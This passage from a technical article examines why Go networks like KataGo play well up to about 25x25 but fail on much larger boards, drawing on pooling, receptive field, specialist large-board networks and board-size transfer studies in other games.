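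In October 2024 a developer called hzyhhzy released a network for this game, along with a modified version of KataGo to run it. The network was fine-tuned from KataGo for positions in which Black starts with 17 to 20 stones or with the entire first line. KataGo's *Extra Networks* relays the developer's advice to set the komi to 20, rather than near 360, when running the network in standard KataGo. The modified program encodes the goal differently, and with komi set to 20, standard KataGo gives the network the input it was trained on.

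With the scaling in Wu's paper, a komi of 20 enters the network as 1.3, and a komi of 360 would enter as 24. The fine-tuned network learned to play for the whole board when it receives 1.3, so for this network the input works as a label for the game and no longer represents how many points White receives.

The rest of the program still treats it as 20 points. According to the notes, scoring goes wrong in variations with passes, presumably because standard KataGo counts the board and adds 20 points for White. If White lives with a ten-point group, White has won at kill-all Go, but by that count Black wins 351 to 30. The notes recommend the modified program for this reason. They give no match results and don't report how an ordinary KataGo network plays the same positions at a komi near 360.

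## How far beyond 19x19 can a Go network play, and why does it fail where it does?

KataGo's main networks train on boards no larger than 19x19, yet they play well up to about 25x25. They make occasional serious mistakes up to 30x30 and frequent ones up to 40x40, and on larger boards they often pass when they should play. Most of the evidence comes from one volunteer's forum report and the developer's release notes. Wu's paper describes the network in enough detail to suggest some causes of these failures.

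### Layers that fit any board, and layers that don't

A convolution computes each point's new values from the old values at that point and its neighbours. In Wu's largest 2019 network, which stores 192 values (channels) per point, an ordinary 3x3 convolution has 3 × 3 × 192 × 192 = 331,776 weights. It uses the same weights at every point, so their number doesn't depend on the size of the board. The layer repeats the calculation 361 times on a 19x19 board and 2,500 times on a 50x50 board.

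A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output. A layer that turns one value at each of the 361 points of a 19x19 board into a score for each of the 362 moves has 361 × 362 = 130,682 weights. On a 21x21 board it would need 441 × 442 = 194,922, and training has produced no values for the extra 64,240. Leela Zero uses fully connected layers to produce its outputs.

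KataGo's outputs don't have this problem. Its policy output is convolutional for every move except the pass. Its value output first averages each channel over the whole board, so the fully connected layers that follow always receive the same number of inputs.

Wu, posting as hexahedron in the forum thread *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, explained in 2020 that a network's layers use the same rules to update every point from its neighbours, so a program can apply them to a board of any size. It remains uncertain whether rules learned on small boards also produce good moves on large ones.

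### Masking

KataGo trains on several board sizes at once, which requires care at the edges. All arrays in a batch must be the same size, so a 9x9 position in a mixed batch occupies one corner of a 19x19 array, with zeros in the rest. The first convolution also computes values just outside the 9x9 board, because the cells there have stones as neighbours. The next convolution would then use those values near the board's edge, where a 9x9 array would be padded with zeros.

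Wu therefore gives the network a mask, an extra plane with ones on the board and zeros elsewhere, and multiplies the activations by it between convolutions. When the network averages over the board, it divides by the number of ones in the mask. The output for a 9x9 position is then the same whatever the size of the array around it. When every position in a batch has the same board size, the program can fit the array to the board and skip the mask.

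Wu's 2019 run used every square board size from 9x9 to 19x19, weighted towards the larger ones. The 19x19 board made up 37.5% of games at first and eventually two thirds, while 9x9 made up about 1% or less. By April 2020, training also included boards as small as 7x7.

Much of what the network learns on one board size carries over to others. Wu trained a comparison network on 19x19 alone. It learned more slowly at first than the main network, which trained on several sizes, but later became stronger on 19x19, by a margin that grew over time. Both differences were small, even though only a minority of the main network's games were on 19x19. This is a good reason to expect some ability on a 21x21 board, but the experiment only covers sizes that were in training.

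### How the board's width enters the calculation

In the middle of a large board, a convolution receives the same input as on a small one. The network can get information about the size of the whole board from its pooling layers. For each channel it pools, such a layer computes three numbers:

- the channel's average over the board
- that average multiplied by (B − 14)/10, where B is the board's width
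- the channel's maximum.

The network then adds weighted sums of these numbers to other channels, equally at every point. In the value output, Wu replaces the maximum with the average multiplied by ((B − 14)² − 10)/100, where 14 is the midpoint between 9 and 19, and 10 is the mean of (B − 14)² over the sizes from 9 to 19.

| Board width | (B − 14)/10 | ((B − 14)² − 10)/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
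| 14 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 1.11 |
| 29 | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| 37 | 2.3 | 5.19 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 12.86 |

On a 29x29 board, the linear factor is 3 times its largest value in training, and the quadratic factor is 14 times its largest. On a 50x50 board, they are 7 and 86 times their largest training values.

The quadratic factor has a sensible purpose. Let m be the average ownership of the board at the end of the game, from −1 (all White) to 1 (all Black). Black's lead before komi is m × B², and

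B² = 206 + 280 × (B − 14)/10 + 100 × ((B − 14)² − 10)/100.

The value output can therefore calculate the exact lead on any square board as a weighted sum of the three pooled numbers, with weights 206, 280 and 100. A network that had learned these weights would calculate the lead correctly on a 50x50 board.

But training only rewards weights that count points accurately on boards from 9x9 to 19x19. Suppose the last weight were 80 instead of 100. If Black has an average ownership of 0.02 on a 19x19 board, the true lead is 7.22 points and the network would calculate 7.16, an error too small to notice. On a 50x50 board, the same average means a lead of 50 points, and the network would calculate 44.9. The real network passes the pooled numbers through further layers, so its errors need not follow this pattern, but they could grow for the same reason.

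Passing could come more directly from how the network evaluates the pass move, since a five-point error in a lead of fifty doesn't make a program stop playing. The network computes a number called a logit for each move and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit for a move on the board comes from the convolutions at that point, while the logit for the pass is just a weighted sum of pooled numbers, including those multiplied by (B − 14)/10.

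Suppose this part of the sum adds 1 to the pass logit at width 19. With the same channel averages, it adds 7.2 at width 50, which makes the odds of a pass against any given move about 490 times higher than at width 19. The larger board has only about 7 times as many moves competing with the pass, so they offset little of that increase. If the weight had the opposite sign, the network would pass far too rarely. The value output might also cause early passes if it scores a large unsettled area as already decided.

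This explanation is a hypothesis. Wu explains why he chose the pooled quantities but doesn't test them above width 19, and later networks may use a modified formula. One could test the hypothesis by running a network on a 40x40 board with both factors fixed at their values for width 19. If the network then passed early less often, the pooling layers would be at least partly responsible.

KataGo 1.16.2, released in June 2025, changed the numeric scaling to make non-finite values and crashes less likely on large boards or with extreme komi. In both cases, the network multiplies some internal value by a number far outside its training range. The fix suggests that values inside the network can then become abnormally large. It doesn't show that the pooling layers cause this, or that moderately oversized values lead to bad moves.

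Wu also tried removing pooling from the main body of the network. That network learned faster at the very start but fell behind later. He suggests one explanation, which he says needs more tests: pooling makes board sizes easy to tell apart, which could reduce how much early learning on small boards carries over to large ones. If he is right, pooling may help a network adapt to the board sizes it trained on but make it less reliable on others.

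### How far information can travel

The network could also fail on a large board because information has too far to travel. A 3x3 convolutional layer carries information one point in each direction, including diagonally. Opposite edges of a 19x19 board are 18 steps apart, so information needs 18 of these layers to cross. On a 50x50 board it needs 49.

Wu's 2019 networks start with a 5x5 convolution, which carries information two points. Each block then has two 3x3 convolutions, which together carry it two points further. The receptive field of a network with n blocks therefore extends 2 + 2n points from its centre.

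| Blocks, in the 2019 design | Reach in points | Largest board it can cross |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 15x15 |
| 10 | 22 | 23x23 |
| 15 | 32 | 33x33 |
| 20 | 42 | 43x43 |

By this count, information can't cross even a 19x19 board in a six-block network. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page has a similar warning about a six-block network that the contributor lionffen trained for 19x19. That network has too few layers to cover the whole board at once, and may be unusually weak in capturing races and in positions with very large dragons (long groups of connected stones).

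A Go network has to carry information at least across the full width of the board, and sometimes much farther. To tell whether two distant stones belong to the same chain, it has to follow the chain from stone to stone, and a winding chain can be much longer than the board is wide. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes two patterns that AlphaZero's design already handles badly on 19x19. One is a long chain that closes into a circle, which most programs with this design misjudge until they lose it. The other is a ladder that zigzags across the whole board.

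Pooling lets information cross the board in a single step, but only as averages and maxima. It can signal at every point that a weak group exists somewhere, but not which group. KataGo also calculates which stones a ladder would capture and which chains have three or fewer liberties (adjacent empty points), and gives the results to the network as input. These calculations don't depend on training, so they work on a board of any size.

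### From 21x21 to 50x50

In 2019, Wu wrote in the thread *A new run of KataGo released* that he thought the best network did okay on board sizes in the low 20s, but he hadn't checked in detail. He expected it to play very poorly on huge boards.

The following April he released a version of the program for boards up to 29x29. In its release notes, KataGo's *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, he reported that the networks mostly seemed very strong on the larger boards. He expected better results on 21x21 and 23x23 than on 27x27 and 29x29, and warned that score estimates might be noisier or biased and that the network might misjudge life and death in extremely large dragons. One would expect these weaknesses from pooling factors outside their range and from limited reach. He also thought that larger networks might extrapolate worse than smaller ones, but gave no comparison.

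That same month, in *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, he wrote that the networks produce "really crazy things" if the program is compiled for board sizes such as 40, 50 or 60.

The most detailed account is by Friday9i, a volunteer who has contributed over four million games to kata1, KataGo's public training run. In March 2025, Friday9i described kata1 networks on large boards in the thread *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*:

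| Board | Play of the kata1 networks |
|---|---|
| Up to 25x25 | Strong |
| Up to 30x30 | Occasional errors, such as passing too early or playing on the first line |
| 30x30 to 40x40 | Frequent errors |
| Above 40x40 | Frequent major mistakes or refusal to play, unless a person supervises almost constantly |
| 7x50 | Quite good, to Friday9i's surprise |

These are one user's impressions, but the developer later gave a broadly similar description. According to the release notes for KataGo version 1.16.0, *New Training Data Gen, Metal Support, Many Bugfixes* (2025), the default networks behave "extremely poorly and nonsensically" well above 25x25, although the release includes builds for boards up to 50x50.

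This assessment is less favourable than the one from 2020, especially for boards between 25x25 and 29x29. The networks had changed since then, and there was also a better opponent to test them against. In 2020 there was no specialist network for large boards, and human players were much too weak to serve as the test instead. On the rating scale in Wu's paper, a superhuman Leela Zero network is about 810 Elo above one at the level of a top amateur, so it could lose 600 points and still beat almost everyone who played it.

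Software also limited testing on large boards. The standard protocol between Go engines and graphical interfaces labels columns with single letters, so it stops at 25x25, and many interfaces don't work above that size.

### The gap to a specialist

Friday9i trained LB28b, a specialist network for large boards, and matched it against s7503, a kata1 network. Each match had about 400 games, with 1,000 visits per move.

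| Board | LB28b's lead over kata1 |
|---|---|
| 19x19 | About 25 Elo |
| 25x25 | About 200 Elo |
| 29x29 | About 600 Elo |

On 29x29, LB28b won 395 games, drew one and lost nine. Counting the draw as half a win, this corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(395.5/9.5) ≈ 648 Elo. With only nine losses, the estimate is uncertain, and its 95% interval is roughly 535 to 760 Elo. Friday9i's figure of "around +600" is well within that range.

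At 19x19, the 25-point lead is within the margin of error for 400 games, about 34 points either way. Friday9i attributes it to a lower learning rate late in training, which is unrelated to board size. So the two networks were nearly equal on 19x19, and the larger gaps come mostly from what the specialist learned about larger boards. Friday9i doesn't give the komi or explain how the openings were varied between games.

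Larger boards might exaggerate differences in strength even between networks trained on them, as a poster called moha argued in the thread *Someone made LZ weights files for board sizes 9-25*. If a game has twice as many moves and the mistakes stay the same size, the expected difference between the players' total errors doubles, but its standard deviation grows only by a factor of √2, so the stronger player wins more often.

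The number of moves grows roughly with the board's area, so moha's argument implies that a small rating gap grows in proportion to the board's width. A gap of 25 points at 19x19 would become about 33 at 25x25 and 38 at 29x29. The measured gaps are many times larger, so this effect explains very little of them.

By the criteria in the first section, kata1 weakens gradually between 19x19 and 29x29. At 25x25 it has a 200-point deficit against the specialist but still wins about 24% of their games. At 29x29 it wins between 2% and 3%. Friday9i gives no match scores above 30x30 but writes that LB28b largely dominates there. KataGo's page on special networks says that M2, the version Friday9i later released, virtually always wins against the official networks on boards in the 30s. The early passes on these boards are a cruder sign that play breaks down somewhere between 30x30 and 50x50.

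The true gaps may be larger, because LB28b was still improving. Between September 2024 and March 2025, it gained about 150 Elo on 37x37 at 1,000 visits. On 50x50 it gained hundreds of Elo, though the size of the gain depended heavily on the number of visits.

### Why does 7x50 go so well?

A 7x50 board is as long as a 50x50 board but has only 350 points, fewer than a 19x19 board. Friday9i found the specialist better than kata1 on this board, but "not insanely better", which suggests that length alone isn't enough to make kata1 play badly.

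The result fits the pooling hypothesis if the program measures board size by area. Wu's paper defines the board size B only for square boards. If the program sets B to the square root of the number of points, B is 18.7 on a 7x50 board. The linear factor is then 0.47 and the quadratic factor 0.12, both within their training ranges. If the program uses the longer side, the factors are the same as on a 50x50 board, and good play would count against the hypothesis.

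Limited reach could still matter on square boards. On a board seven points wide, whether most groups live or die depends on what is nearby, so a network may rarely need information from 40 points away. The kata1 networks had also trained on rectangular boards, so narrow shapes were not new to them.

Testing boards of equal length and increasing width would help separate these explanations. An 18x50 board has as many points as a 30x30 board. If area matters, kata1 should make about as many errors on both, but if length matters, it should do worse on 18x50. A complete test would also vary the network's design, as some controlled experiments in Hex (a game in which players connect opposite sides of the board) have done.

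### Training for large boards

Friday9i's project took over a year on three consumer GPUs. It started in late 2023 from KataGo's latest 18-block network, with games on boards up to 29x29. In early 2024, after solving some stability problems, Friday9i raised the maximum size to 50x50 and gradually increased the share of very large boards. Some games used rectangular boards, such as 7x50.

Only about 15% of the training data came from these games. The other 85% was ordinary kata1 data, which Friday9i placed in 50x50 arrays so the network could train on both together. This mix probably explains why the specialist lost no strength on 19x19.

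In September 2024 Friday9i switched to a 28-block network. It first trained on the 18-block network's games and was stronger than that network on every board size. It then generated its own games. The comparison doesn't show whether larger networks extrapolate worse, which was Wu's question, because both networks had trained on large boards.

Friday9i started from the official networks and kept their design, and further training was enough for solid play at 50x50. The official networks must therefore have enough layers for a board that size, at least for most positions. They may still fail there because training on 19x19 never required them to carry signals farther than the width of that board. As a rough illustration, if a signal kept 90% of its strength at each step, 15% would remain after the 18 steps across a 19x19 board, but only 0.6% after the 49 steps across a 50x50 board.

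The specialist still made occasional scoring errors on boards above 37x37, mostly of no more than a few points but in rare cases much larger. On boards above about 40x40, it also left dame (neutral points between the players' areas) unfilled at the end of the game, although under area scoring each is worth a point to whoever fills it. KataGo's page repeats these warnings for M2 but still recommends it as the best network for large boards as of mid-2025.

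Counting is the last thing to improve, probably because a local pattern looks much the same on any board, while small errors in estimating the score add up over as many as 2,500 points. These errors matter mainly in close games, so match results may hardly reflect them.

### A network that never trained on 19x19

The 19x19 size isn't special to the network, so a network trained on smaller boards should also be able to play on boards larger than those it trained on. In December 2020, the KataGo project finished a short test run called Rect15. Its 20-block network trained only on rectangular boards up to 15x15, including very elongated ones such as 6x15.

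According to KataGo's page, Rect15 is weak on 19x19 for a Go program but may still be very strong compared with human amateurs. The page gives no match results. Rect15 also had much less training than KataGo's main networks, so its weakness isn't due only to the unfamiliar board size.

Going from 15 to 19 increases the width by 27%. The same relative increase from 19 gives about 24, a width at which Friday9i still found the main networks strong. A better test, which would be easy to run, is to match Rect15 against another network at both 15x15 and 19x19. If Rect15 fell much further behind on the larger board than moha's argument predicts, the extra deficit would measure what it lost by extrapolating.

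### Leela Zero on other boards

Leela Zero can't play on other board sizes without modification because it has fully connected layers. In 2019 somebody released a program that converts its weights from 19x19 to any size from 9x9 to 25x25. The convolutions can stay as they are, so the program only has to produce new weights for the final layers. bernds, a 2-dan player, rebuilt Leela Zero for 21x21 and loaded the converted weights. It beat him easily.

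Beating a 2-dan amateur is a weak test for a superhuman program, but a forum user called And ran longer matches on 13x13, reported in *gtp4zen works with boards 9, 13, and 11!* (2019). A converted Leela Master network won 89 of 100 games against Zen 7, an older commercial program, at ten seconds per move. The komi was 7.5, which is close to fair on 13x13, so board size was the main unfamiliar setting.

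Zen's strength on 13x13 is uncertain, so it is better to compare the network with the same opponent on both boards. *Program for converting networks 19x19 to 13x13 network* (And, 2019) reports 200-game matches between a 15-block Leela Zero network and KataGo's 20-block network. The Leela Zero network was converted for 13x13 and left unchanged for 19x19.

| Time per move | Converted, on 13x13 | Unconverted, on 19x19 |
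|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 39 wins, 161 losses (246 Elo behind) | 34 wins, 166 losses (275 Elo behind) |
| 10 seconds | 26 wins, 174 losses (330 Elo behind) | 43 wins, 157 losses (225 Elo behind) |

The conclusion after the two-second matches was that the converted network "plays strong". In those matches it did about as well on 13x13 as the original did on 19x19. In the ten-second matches it did about 105 Elo worse, which is probably too much to be chance alone.

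The comparison slightly favours the converted network. KataGo had trained on 13x13, but by moha's argument a smaller board should narrow the gap between two players. If the gap scales with board width, a deficit of 275 Elo at 19x19 would become about 190 at 13x13, and 225 would become about 155. The converted network's actual deficits at the two speeds were larger than these by about 60 and 175 points. So the network probably lost some strength in the conversion, but far less than one might expect after training only on 19x19.

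Leela Zero was built for a single board size, yet most of its skill was evidently in convolutional layers that also work on other sizes. The tests don't include a match on a board larger than 19x19, where information has to travel further across the board. They also don't show how much the network's strength depends on how the converter fills in the last layers. Testing a deliberately poor conversion of the same network would show that.

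### Specialising in 9x9

A network can also lose its ability to play on a board size it was trained on. In October 2023, KataGo's developers released a 9x9 network that had trained for several months on three GPUs, starting from the main networks. Almost all of its training games were on 9x9, from a wide variety of starting positions. They added a tiny number of games on boards from 7x7 to 11x11 so that the network wouldn't entirely lose what it had learned about how things scale with board size.

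According to the release notes, KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* was up to 200 Elo stronger on 9x9 than the main networks in some fast tests with varied openings. The main networks had also trained plenty on 9x9, so the gap measures how much strength a network loses by covering many sizes. The figure depends on the openings and the number of visits, because many 9x9 games between strong programs end in draws at a fair komi.

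On 19x19 the network still runs, but its evaluations have become less accurate and moved well away from fair. It also seems to have lost some important joseki (standard corner sequences). The notes predict that it is worse in large fights and with large dragons, but they include no 19x19 match results.

The original network already had its convolutions, pooling layers and 19x19 training before the fine-tuning began. Months of 9x9 games then changed its weights, with very few games on other board sizes to keep those changes from harming play there. The systematic shift in evaluation is what one would expect if the weights in the pooling layers were free to drift. In 9x9 games the board width B is always 9, so the factor (B − 14)/10 in the scaled average is always −0.5. A change in the weight on the plain average can then cancel a change in the weight on the scaled average, so 9x9 games alone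 can't determine the two weights separately. At width 19 the factor is +0.5, and the same changes no longer cancel.

For example, adding 1 to the weight on the plain average and 2 to the weight on the scaled one changes nothing at width 9, because 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0. At width 19, the same change adds twice the channel's average. The few games on 7x7 to 11x11 only weakly counteract such a drift. The weights of Friday9i's large-board network couldn't drift this way, because 85% of its training data was ordinary.

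### The networks of 2026

All of the measured results on boards larger than 19x19 are for networks from 2025 or earlier. In March and April 2026, KataGo added two strong networks, with 28 and 40 blocks, from the contributor hzy and the company ZhiziGo. The announcements cover their general strength but not their play on large boards. The KataGo program still supports large boards, and version 1.16.5, from May 2026, comes with a separate build for sizes up to 50x50.

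KataGo made a larger change in August 2026, when it released networks based on transformers, the design behind large language models. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results by board size.

In a standard transformer layer, every point can take information directly from every other point, so even on a 50x50 board the distance between points would not limit reach. But the network also has to learn how distance affects play, and in training on 19x19 it never sees two points more than 18 steps apart in either direction. On a 50x50 board, attention at each point would also have to select among 2,500 points instead of 361. Transformer networks may therefore fail at different board sizes from convolutional ones, and repeating Friday9i's matches at 25x25 and 29x29 with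 transformer networks would be an easy way to find out.

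## What have controlled experiments on board size found?

Researchers have also studied board size with small networks whose training and opponents they could control. *Train on Small, Play the Large* (Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, 2021) traces the idea of training on a small board and playing on a larger one back to at least 2007, when a network trained on amateur 9x9 Go games agreed well with professional moves on 19x19.

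Five studies from 2018 to 2024 tried this with modern networks, using designs that avoid the layers that tie a network to one board size. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv used a graph network, in which every point of the board is a node and each layer updates a node from its neighbours. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (Rigaux and Kashima, 2024) used a graph network for chess, with squares as nodes and possible moves as links. *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2018) and *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) kept convolutions and dropped fully connected layers, much as KataGo does. *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) used transformers.

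| Study | Network | Trained on | Tested on | Opponent | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Convolutional, 10 blocks | Hex 9x9 or 13x13 | Hex 8x8 to 13x13 | Older search programs, or none (move prediction) | 10,000 simulations, or none (move prediction) |
| Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv | Graph, 3 layers | Othello 5x5 to 8x8, Gomoku 5x5 to 9x9, Go up to 9x9 | Up to 20x20 | Simple heuristic, AlphaZero-style networks | 100 simulations |
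| Soemers and colleagues | Convolutional, 10 blocks | One variant of a game | The game's other variants, and other games | Specialist for the tested variant | 800 iterations |
| Rigaux and Kashima | Graph, 10 blocks | Chess 5x5 | Chess 8x8 | Saved copies of several networks | Gumbel MuZero (a form of tree search) |
| Fujita | Transformer, 1 to 8 encoder layers | Connect 4, Gomoku and Othello, each on a small or a large board | The other board | Specialists, AlphaZero, older methods | 200 to 400 simulations |

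All five tested networks with their weights unchanged, and all but Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv also fine-tuned some on the new board.

### Is it enough to remove the size-dependent layers?

The Hex network has about 186,000 weights, and all but a few hundred of them work on any board size. Gao and colleagues add a row of stones along each side of the board, in the colour of the player who has to connect that side to the opposite one, so the input shows the goal at every size. The network learned from the games of an older search program, MoHex 2.0. They tested it without search by counting how often its first choice matched the move played.

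A network trained on 13x13 predicted moves better on 8x8 and 9x9 than on 13x13, partly because smaller boards offer fewer moves to choose from. A network trained on 9x9 made reasonable predictions on 13x13, but they were much worse than those of the network trained on 13x13. All its layers could run on the larger board, but some of what they had learned on 9x9 didn't work there. Limited reach can't explain the difference, since the 21 convolutional layers carry information 21 points and crossing a 13x13 board takes only 12.

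Soemers and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which the same architecture transferred well or failed completely within one game, depending on the board sizes. Their networks have no size-dependent layers and run in Ludii, a system that describes hundreds of board games in a common format. In Breakthrough, where players race to get a piece across the board, the network trained on 6x6 lost all 300 games it played on 8x8 against the network trained on 8x8. But the 8x8 network won 77% of its games on 10x10 against the network trained on 10x10.

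How well a small-board network plays on a larger board also depends on how far local patterns decide the game. As the simplest way to reuse such a network, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv applied a convolutional network trained on a small board to every sub-board of that size and averaged the results. Against an AlphaZero-style opponent trained on the full board, this scored 74% in Gomoku on 17x17 but only 10% in Othello on 16x16. Gomoku's goal of five stones in a row fits inside a small window, while an Othello move can flip a line of discs that runs across the whole board.

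Their graph network scored 100% and 54% against the same two opponents. It has only three layers, each of which passes information one step horizontally or vertically, so information would normally travel at most three steps. An additional node connected to every point lets information travel between distant points, which is roughly what KataGo's pooling layers do.

Fujita's study compares three transformer designs that all accept any board size. When moved from 9x9 to 6x6 Gomoku, AlphaViT was 119 Elo behind a version of itself specialized for 6x6, and AlphaVDA was 510 Elo behind its own specialist. AlphaVDA stores a list of learned vectors for the possible moves and resizes it to fit the number of moves on the board. If it resizes the list without regard to rows, as Fujita's formulas suggest, the rows no longer line up. For example, the vector for the first point in the second row on 6x6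 would come from the middle of the second row on 9x9. This could make the network mix up positions on an unfamiliar board size, though Fujita doesn't test this explanation.

AlphaViT has a milder version of the same problem. Unlike a convolution, it adds a learned code for each board position, and it rescales these codes to fit the size of the board. Neighbouring points therefore have more similar codes on a larger board, even though a winning row is still five points long.

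### Are larger boards harder than smaller ones?

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv's main results seem to show that larger boards are easier. Their graph network trained for about three days on small boards. It played against AlphaZero-style networks that had trained on the large board for nearly ten times as long.

| Game | Board | Graph network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | 16x16 | 54% |
| Othello | 20x20 | 84% |
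| Gomoku | 17x17 | 100% |
| Gomoku | 19x19 | 100% |

The graph network's Othello results probably improved further from its training range because its opponent got worse, since the network itself is unlikely to have played better there. Training on a larger board is slower and the game is harder to learn, so the same number of days produces a weaker specialist. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, a 2021 study of Hex, found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance grows exponentially with board size. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv also had to give the opponents a shallower network than AlphaZero's because of limited hardware, and they say the 19x19 Gomoku opponent played poorly against every challenger.

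Their Go tests have the same problem. The graph network, which trained on boards up to 9x9, won about 68% of games on 9x9 and 77.5% on 15x15, but the 9x9 opponent had trained for 20 days and the 15x15 opponent for only 10.

A comparison with a fixed opponent is more informative. Against a simple hand-written player on 16x16 Othello, the graph network scored 85% after three days of training on small boards, while the same kind of network scored 32% after three days of training on 16x16. This is good evidence that small boards are an efficient way to learn a game and that much of the learning carries over to larger ones. Nobody fully trained a 16x16 specialist, so we don't know how far the small-board network falls short of one.

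Soemers and colleagues trained each network for 20 hours, whatever its board size, and their Hex results show the same effect. The network trained on 7x7 scored 38% against the specialist on 9x9 and 15% on 11x11, as one would expect if its play weakened further from its training size. But it scored 77% on 13x13 and 92% on 19x19, evidently because the specialists on those two boards had learned very little.

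The same imbalance in training affects transfer to smaller boards. The transferred networks scored below 50% in every pair of sizes that Soemers and colleagues tested, but they had also completed fewer rounds of training than their opponents. Neither set of results can show whether transfer to larger or smaller boards is harder.

You can avoid part of this problem by keeping the opponent fixed and varying the board size the challenger was trained on. On 19x19 Gomoku, networks trained on 9x9, 13x13 and 15x15 boards scored 19%, 62% and 66% against the same specialist. In Yavalath, a line game on hexagonal boards, networks trained on boards of side 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 scored 0.3%, 4%, 25%, 58% and 53% on side 8. The networks from the smallest boards did worst, even though small boards allow more training in the same time. So distance from the training size seems to weaken play, although networks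 may also learn less about the game from a very small board.

Fujita's study comes closest to a fair test of whether the direction of transfer between board sizes matters, because each network trained for 1,000 iterations on one board and then played on the other. The table shows how far AlphaViT fell behind the AlphaViT network trained specifically for that board.

| Game | Boards | Deficit on the larger board | Deficit on the smaller board |
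|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 5x4 and 7x6 | 644 Elo | 234 Elo |
| Gomoku | 6x6 and 9x9 | 413 Elo | 119 Elo |
| Othello | 6x6 and 8x8 | 535 Elo | 144 Elo |

In all three games, networks lost much more rating when moved to a larger board than when moved to a smaller one. But rating differences tend to be larger on larger boards, so the raw numbers exaggerate the contrast. One way to correct for this is to divide each deficit by the gap between AlphaZero and a random player on the same board. The loss is still greater when moving up, at 47% against 32% in Connect 4, 31% against 12% in Gomoku, and 44% against 12% in Othello.

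The results for Fujita's other two designs are less clear. They lost more raw Elo on the larger board in five of six cases, but after the same correction, which board shows the larger loss varies from game to game. AlphaViT's pattern may therefore depend partly on its design.

Despite its large deficit, the small-board AlphaViT was still rated above a plain tree search with 400 random simulations per move on the larger Gomoku and Othello boards, which suggests that some of its skill carried over. In Connect 4, it was rated about 300 points below that search.

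These networks are tiny by current standards. Friday9i's 2025 matches made a similar comparison with much stronger networks. AlphaViT lost 535 Elo when the Othello board became a third wider, while KataGo's main network was about 200 Elo behind the specialist at 25x25, which is also about a third wider than its largest training size. With boards about 50% wider, AlphaViT lost 413 Elo in Gomoku and KataGo was about 600 Elo behind. The games differ too much for a firm conclusion, but KataGo's training on many sizes may have helped it with the smaller increase. AlphaViT trained on only one size, so it could not learn how play changes with board size.

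### What does fine-tuning add?

Fine-tuning can change a network's performance on a new board size within a few rounds of training. Rigaux and Kashima trained a graph network on 5x5 chess for 100 iterations and rated it on the full 8x8 board before any training on that size. They then trained it on 8x8 for another 100 iterations of 256 games each.

| Training on 8x8 | Rating on 8x8 |
|---|---|
| None | 807 ± 46 |
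| A couple of iterations | 1181 ± 50 |
| 100 iterations | 1876 ± 47 |

The ratings are on the study's own scale, where the average over all the saved networks is 1,000. The unchanged network played better than a small AlphaZero-style network trained on 8x8 for 500 iterations, which ended at 667. However, the smaller network had little tuning and only 5 blocks of layers, while AlphaZero had 40 residual layers.

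The input also helped the unchanged network by encoding, for every possible move, whether it is legal and which kinds of piece could make it. The network therefore didn't have to infer how a bishop moves on a larger board, but it did have to estimate what the pieces are worth. In a sample game, Rigaux and Kashima noticed that it seemed to undervalue a knight, which they attribute to the knight being more constrained on 5x5.

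A couple of iterations, totaling a few hundred games, then raised the rating by 374 points, enough for the new version to beat the old one about nine times in ten. But the final rating was only comparable to that of a smaller graph network trained on 8x8 from scratch for about as many iterations. Rigaux and Kashima trained each network once and don't report a run of the larger one from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much of the head start remained at the end.

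Soemers and colleagues measured many more cases before and after fine-tuning, each time against the specialist for the tested variant:

| Game | Trained on | Tested on | Unchanged | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 6x6 | 8x8 | 0% | 87% |
| Gomoku | 9x9 | 19x19 | 19% | 78% |
| Gomoku | 19x19 | 9x9 | 20% | 56% |
| Hex | 9x9 | 11x11 | 56% | 73% |
| Hex | 13x13 | 9x9 | 1% | 28% |
| Konane (a jumping game) | 12x12 | 8x8 | 0% | 21% |
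| Hex | 11x11, usual goal | 11x11, reversed goal | 0% | 98% |

The last row shows why a head start is weaker evidence than strong play with unchanged weights, since a network can do well after fine-tuning even if its play was completely wrong beforehand. In misère Hex, the player who connects the two sides loses. A network trained on ordinary Hex lost every game of misère Hex, as expected if it was still playing to connect. After 20 hours of further training, it won 98% of games against a misère Hex specialist. Skill at judging connections helps a player either make or avoid them, and training can reverse how the network uses that skill.

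The comparison also favours the fine-tuned network, which trained for 20 hours on the first variant and 20 on the second, while its opponent trained for 20 hours in total. A score above 50% might come partly from the extra training. An opponent trained for 40 hours on the tested variant would be a better control, but that comparison would test whether transfer saves training time, not whether the original network could already play the variant.

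Some networks that started badly never recovered, even with twice the training. In a variant of Hex that counts only diagonal connections, the network trained on 19x19 lost every game on 11x11 before and after fine-tuning. Soemers and colleagues suspected that a bad initial policy might produce bad training games, so they also tried resetting the final layers before fine-tuning. This made little difference overall, and it raised the Hex network's score only to 6.5%.

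Results on transfer between different games need the same caution. Most networks almost never won when applied unchanged to a new game, but one trained on Minishogi, a 5x5 form of Shogi, won 97% of its games at full Shogi. The opponent was probably very weak, since a network trained on Hasami Shogi also won 53% of its games against it. Hasami Shogi uses the same 9x9 board as Shogi but has only one kind of piece, while Shogi has 14.

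In the Hex study, fine-tuning mainly saved training time. Gao and colleagues trained the 9x9 network further on 13x13 games. After 10 passes through the data, it won 72% of games against MoHex 2.0 when used with search. A network trained from random weights needed more than 40 passes to reach that win rate. Before fine-tuning, the 9x9 network had won 54% on the 13x13 board.

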